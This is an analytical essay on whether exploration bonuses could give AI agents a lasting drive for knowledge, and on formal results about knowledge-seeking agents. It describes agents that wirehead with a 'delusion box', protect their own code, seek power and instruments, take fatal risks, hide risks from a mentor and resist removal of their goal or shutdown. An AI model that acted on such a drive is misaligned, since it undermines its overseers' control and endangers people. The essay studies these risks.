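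A test that finds no information-seeking should also be run on an agent whose exploration bonus is still active. If even that agent does not seek the information on offer, the test cannot detect a drive. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) describes how this can happen with a Plan2Explore agent, which seeks out places where its prediction models disagree. After the agent had spent 500,000 steps in an empty arena, a new object appeared. The agent was slow to approach it, even with its exploration reward still on, because its world model was slow to learn about the object. Changing which past experiences the model trained on solved the problem. Amayuelas and colleagues make a related point that, until someone tests agents whose inner workings are hard to inspect, we should conclude that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in them, not that they lack it.

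Researchers have carried out parts of this programme, but each experiment below leaves a gap.

| Test | Related experiment | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the bonus | Campos and colleagues switched from a novelty reward to game scores | A direct measure of how much the agents still explored |
| Price information | Huang and colleagues asked models about exploration that has a cost | A price the model really pays |
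| Offer useless information | Monkeys gave up juice to see a cue that could not change their reward | The same choice for a trained AI agent |
| Offer unneeded access | Huang and colleagues placed a link to restricted data near an agent's task | A separate count of how often agents opened it |
| Vary the bonus | Zhai and colleagues trained a search agent with and without a bonus | Equal training, and a measure of unnecessary searching |

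The last of these would be the easiest to extend. Zhai and colleagues compared how many questions each agent could solve, which does not show whether the bonus made an agent search more than it needed to. They also found that training on the task reward mainly improved how the agent used what it retrieved, rather than what it searched for. A follow-up could give both agents questions they can already answer, penalize each search, and count the searches they still make.

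Small grid worlds would suit a first trial of all five tests, because the experimenter can calculate exactly what each piece of information is worth and can train many agents. A positive result would show that a bonus can leave an agent with a lasting drive to seek information. Researchers could then run the same tests on language models, where the value of a search is much harder to calculate.

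## What an agent that valued knowledge for its own sake would do

A lasting drive for knowledge would do little harm in a grid world. In an agent with money, tools and internet access, its effects would depend on what the agent could do to learn more. Theorists have studied the extreme case, an ideal agent that wants nothing but knowledge. Their results do not depend on how such a drive arises, so they do not show whether training would produce one.

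### An agent that wants to know which world it is in

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent whose goal is to gather as much information as possible about an unknown world. In the most general version, the agent considers every world that a computer program could simulate, including worlds with random events. It gives simpler worlds a higher probability, following Ray Solomonoff's rule. A world whose shortest program has 20 bits gets roughly a thousandth of the probability of one that needs only 10. No real computer could do the full calculation, so the agent is a theoretical ideal.

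The agent's reward is the information it gains about which of the worlds it considers possible is the real one, measured as the KL divergence from its starting beliefs to its current ones. It follows the plan with the highest expected reward by some future date. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that such an agent has no trade-off between exploration and exploitation, because exploration is its only goal.

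Orseau and colleagues prove that a knowledge-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Many agents never learn this. An agent that always turns left, for example, can predict its own future perfectly and still know nothing about the path on the right. A knowledge-seeking agent has reason to try that path as long as the environments it still considers possible differ there. But the information left to gain can run out. An agent that starts with 20 bits of uncertainty can gain at most 20 bits on average over its lifetime, so the average number of occasions on which it expects to gain at least a tenth of a bit is at most 200.

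The 2013 agent also ignores noise, unlike its predecessor. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent that explores its world without a teacher and treats every surprise as knowledge. This is correct in a world without randomness, where each surprise rules out some of the candidates, but in a world with randomness it leads to the noisy-TV problem. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau says the older agent might stare at a detuned television forever. The newer one loses interest once the picture is random under all the remaining candidates, because another look cannot change their probabilities.

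### Self-deception and survival

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined giving four ideal agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Three of the agents use it:

- The reward maximiser sets its reward to 1 forever. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it starts using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.
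- The goal seeker shows itself the observations that would count as reaching its goal.
- The prediction seeker, which wants to be right about what it will see next, feeds itself a sequence it can predict.

The knowledge seeker has no lasting use for the box. It already knows what its own program will display, so it learns nothing about the outside world from the display. Orseau says in the interview that knowledge may be the only interesting goal an agent can't fake in this way, though he isn't certain.

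That argument assumes the agent is an ideal reasoner. A real agent could write a program whose output it cannot predict and study that output instead of the world. For a learner that only estimates frequencies, a program that prints the digits of π is one example. Ring and Orseau also argue informally, and they apply their argument to the older agent for worlds without randomness.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agents' code, so that an agent can in effect die. Under some simplifying conditions, a reward maximiser with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it gets the maximum reward as long as its code stays intact. The knowledge seeker also protects its code, since a damaged agent would learn less, but it keeps investigating the outside world. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the most suitable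 design for artificial general intelligence.

A knowledge-seeking agent would pursue its goal faithfully, but that does not make it safe for others. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, warn that reward maximisers have an incentive to gain power so that they can control their own reward. A knowledge seeker lacks that motive but has a similar one, because better instruments and access to more places would let it learn more. People also could not keep it satisfied with a delusion box.

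The agent also protects itself only while it has more to learn. Orseau and colleagues show that the 2013 agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it could learn nothing more. Suppose that pulling a lever would reveal 5 bits but has a 10% chance of destroying the agent, which could safely learn another 20 bits elsewhere. Pulling the lever first gives 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23 bits on average, never pulling it gives 20, and pulling it last gives 25. If the agent has enough time, it will do all the safe experiments first and then pull the lever, when it has nothing else to learn. A risk that the lever would also destroy the nearest town would change this calculation only if the agent could still learn something from the town.

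### Trying everything

Danger is harder to avoid for an agent that must eventually find the best policy wherever it is. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents with a guarantee called strong asymptotic optimality. In every world with computable probabilities, the agent's expected return must approach the best return still available to it:

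$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \big[ V^*(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \big] = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

$V^*$ is the best possible value after the history $h_t$, and $V^\pi$ is the value of what the agent actually does. Both are scaled between 0 and 1. The criterion is weaker than it may seem, since an agent in a trap satisfies it when nothing better is available from inside the trap.

According to the theorem, for any event, such an agent will, with probability 1, either cause it or reach a point after which it is inaccessible. An event is inaccessible when the agent will never again have a recognisable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can no longer do anything that might destroy it has usually lost most of its abilities.

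The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a red button five times, with bad results, and never presses it again. In some possible world that looks identical so far, a sixth press would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent would fall short of the best policy forever in that world, which breaks the guarantee. So it has to press the button a sixth time, and by the same argument a seventh. This applies to any computable plan of any length, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt at some plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

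The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the guarantee covers every computable world, so the agent can't rule out in advance that the sixth press leads to a paradise where it can get almost the maximum reward forever. The second is that the real world contains no such paradise. An agent that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that every known agent with the guarantee tries everything even without the second assumption. They also prove a slightly weaker version for agents that only approach the best return on average over time.

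No trained neural network has a guarantee like this, and the theorem gives no time limit for the destruction, so it doesn't imply that an agent trained with an exploration bonus will destroy itself. It shows that designers have to choose between guaranteeing that an agent will eventually find the best policy in any world and guaranteeing that it will never try anything fatal. Most exploration theory avoids this choice by assuming that an agent can recover from every mistake. The theorem applies to any event that the agent's observations would record, so the agent could also destroy something or someone other than itself.

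AIXI, an ideal agent that maximises its expected reward, can stop exploring, so it lacks the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either never gives a reward or starts giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time, and the agent initially considers these equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start and keeping to it if it gives a reward is worth 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from never trying it. But after a failure at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent gives up, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable even though it may miss a large reward.

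The theorem covers agents that maximise a reward from the environment, not pure knowledge seekers. But two of the agents it covers, BayesExp and Inq, explore by acting as knowledge seekers for limited periods. During each period they count only what they will learn before it ends, so a fatal experiment at the last step does not reduce that total.

### Leaving risky exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' alternative is an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own initiative. It either takes the action that looks best for its task or hands control to a mentor, who could be a human or a trusted program. The more Mentee expects to learn by watching, the more likely it is to hand over. For a period of m steps with an expected information gain of V bits, the formula uses

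$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{\eta}{m} V\right)$$

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. The probability of handing over is a weighted average of this quantity over periods of every length, including periods that began a few steps ago. With η = 0.1, a ten-step period that should reveal 2 bits contributes 0.02 before weighting.

Mentee is guaranteed to earn at least as much reward in the long run as the mentor would. The probability that it hands over to the mentor also falls to zero, because there is only a finite amount to learn. The proofs of both results assume, among other things, that Mentee considers the mentor's policy as a possibility from the start.

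In a test on a grid of 100 squares, each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave any agent entering it a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor. It also earned more than three agents guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

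It is generous to assume a mentor who knows every trap, and the grid was tiny. Even in theory, only the exploration is safe, and Mentee can still walk into a trap while doing what it wrongly believes is best for the task. It also has no reason to learn about anything its mentor would never try, so it gives up some discoveries for safety. The knowledge it expects to gain affects when it asks for help but not which risks it takes.

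### The claim that curiosity would protect people

Elon Musk has argued that a curious AI would look after people without such supervision. In 2023, just after starting the AI company xAI, he said that a "maximally curious" AI that tried to understand the universe would favour humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with morality because someone would have to decide whose morality to use, and he feared that the programmed morality could flip to its opposite.

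Musk returned to the subject in February 2026, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison for the podcast Cheeky Pint. According to a summary of the interview, *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*, he argued that xAI's mission to understand the universe implies carrying intelligence and consciousness into the future, which gives an AI a reason to preserve humanity. But AIs might carry both forward without humans. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, a critical review, concludes that Musk seems not to mind whether humans survive as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

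Scott Alexander makes the most detailed case against the 2023 version in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He points out that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is usually bad for the flies. He argues that a curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might also dissect a few thousand people to work out the general principles, then rely on simulations.

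A defender of Musk could reply that harming people destroys information. People in tanks reveal little about how free people live, and an AI that wiped out the only known civilisation could never check its conclusions about it. This is a good reason for a curious AI to hesitate, but the AI would be protecting humanity only as a source of data. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate the average of any measurable trait to within about 1% of its standard deviation. The other eight billion people would mostly add details about individuals. An AI that valued every fact equally would want those details, but it would also want the position of every molecule in the air, and describing a litre of air takes far more bits than all the books ever written.

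Alexander also expects the AI to lose interest in humans eventually. Researchers have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to less pleasant experiments once they knew. After a thousand years of studying happy humans, an AI might prefer to replace them with intelligent lizards. One answer is that humanity, unlike a rock, keeps producing new things to learn. Orseau expects the 2013 agent to leave a source of information after a while and return to it later, so a loss of interest need not be permanent. But the AI would compare humanity with everything else it could do with the same land and energy. To survive on these terms, people would have to remain among the most informative uses of those resources, and they would be at risk whenever the AI's attention was elsewhere.

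His third objection is that developers can't choose which kind of curiosity they get. An AI might pass every test by exploring Guatemala and the moons of Neptune while wanting complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which it could get most easily by emptying the solar system. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would make the world harder to know. A third might prefer random noise to people because noise is more complex.

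Some formal definitions of curiosity avoid these particular disasters. Orseau and colleagues' agent gets no reward from noise, and it would not empty the solar system to complete its knowledge, because it is rewarded for learning and there is little to learn from empty space. But this helps only if the trained agent has exactly the right definition, and Viteri and colleagues' alarm example showed that even an ideal agent behaves very differently under different rewards that all sound like curiosity. Alexander accepts that every AI company faces the same problem with any goal. He considers curiosity a worse choice mainly because developers can test whether an AI follows orders on today's office work, but they have much less to check if its goal is to understand the universe.

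In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue more briefly that an artificial superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths. They also doubt that training an AI to seek truth would make it care about truth. They cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after the company told it not to avoid well-supported claims that were politically incorrect. That incident shows how poorly developers control their models, but it is weak evidence of what an AI devoted to truth would do.

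Their efficiency argument is harder to answer. Sparing humanity might take almost nothing from a superintelligence, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but an AI that cared only about truth would have no reason to accept even a tiny loss unless people made up for it with knowledge. If the AI also cared a little about people, that might be enough to save them, but its concern for them, rather than its curiosity, would have made it safe.

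Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI and objects only to making it the whole safety plan.

### Curiosity that pays for better instruments

*Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) proposes building agents whose central motive is curiosity, in the form of learning progress. An agent can make progress only on what it can sense, process and affect. If its camera, memory or computing power limits how fast it learns, it should improve whichever holds it back most, as long as the improvement is worth the resources it takes. Csaky concludes that curiosity creates pressure to expand the agent's capabilities. He considers this part of the purpose, since he wants AI to extend what people and their tools can sense, understand and do together, though a safety researcher might list it as a danger.

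The agent maximises learning progress minus four costs:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t-1} \big( r_t - \lambda_O C_O - \lambda_E C_E - \lambda_C C_C - \lambda_M C_M \big)\right]$$

The C terms are the costs of observing, acting, computing and maintaining memory, and each λ weights one of them. Csaky predicts that an agent able to modify its own senses and controls will keep improving them until the costs outweigh the gains. An agent that never invests despite clear benefits, or one that always invests too much whatever the cost, would count against this prediction. The proposal includes a plan for small experiments but no results yet.

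Suppose a better sensor would add 0.5 to the agent's learning progress at every step. At γ = 0.99, the sensor is worth about 50 in total, so a one-time penalty of 40 won't deter the agent from acquiring it. At γ = 0.999, the sensor is worth about 500, so the one-time penalty needed to deter the agent is ten times larger. A penalty of more than 0.5 at every step would deter it at either discount factor.

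All four resources come from the agent's own budget, so reading a private file uses as much as reading a public one of the same length. Csaky also suggests that an agent aware of its limitations may be most curious about what would happen if some of them disappeared, because that is the hardest future to predict. If he is right, a restriction could attract the agent's attention simply because it exists. He wants such agents to learn in the physical world rather than in a computer sandbox. Cohen and colleagues lean toward a more protected setting, comparing safe exploration to childhood, in which parents try to ensure that a child might break an arm but not a neck.

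### What limits would have to achieve

The obvious response to these dangers is to narrow the agent's curiosity, increase the penalty for gathering information, or let someone else decide what the agent may investigate.

Limiting what an agent is curious about does not limit the means it uses to find out. An agent that is curious only about one protein could still want every computer on Earth to simulate it. A narrow question also does not guarantee that the agent will stop. If it is 99.9% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question, it still has 0.011 bits to gain, and if it wants nothing else, it will use whatever resources it has to reduce the remaining doubt. So the designer has to limit the agent's tools as well as its topic, and set a level of certainty beyond which more evidence brings no reward.

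A penalty for obtaining information has to account for harm to other people and grow with the amount the agent could learn. Suppose an agent values information at 0.5 per bit and faces a penalty of 1,000 for opening a restricted archive. The penalty would deter it if the archive held a thousand bits, worth 500, but not if it held a million, worth 500,000. The designer could cap the total value of information at, say, 10. But if the agent expects anyone to notice only one intrusion in ten, a penalty of 50 has an expected value of only 5, so the penalty would have to exceed 100 to deter the agent from gaining the full 10.

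The Mentee agent has limited authority, and this works partly because it does not value knowledge for its own sake. It pursues a task reward, and a fixed rule determines when the mentor takes over. An agent that valued knowledge for its own sake would have reasons to choose a more adventurous mentor, to hide risks from a cautious one, and to avoid being switched off while it still had something to learn. A mentor who only approved or rejected the agent's plans would also have to recognise the danger in them. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions simply because it would never occur to them, and still fail to see the danger when an agent proposes it.

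Alexander recommends first building an AI that follows orders. Its owner could then order it to be as curious as possible, and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. The sequence matters because an AI whose deepest goal is curiosity has a reason to prevent its owner from removing that goal. The assistant that valued information at 0.5 per bit, for example, would have chosen to keep that value when offered the chance to delete it.
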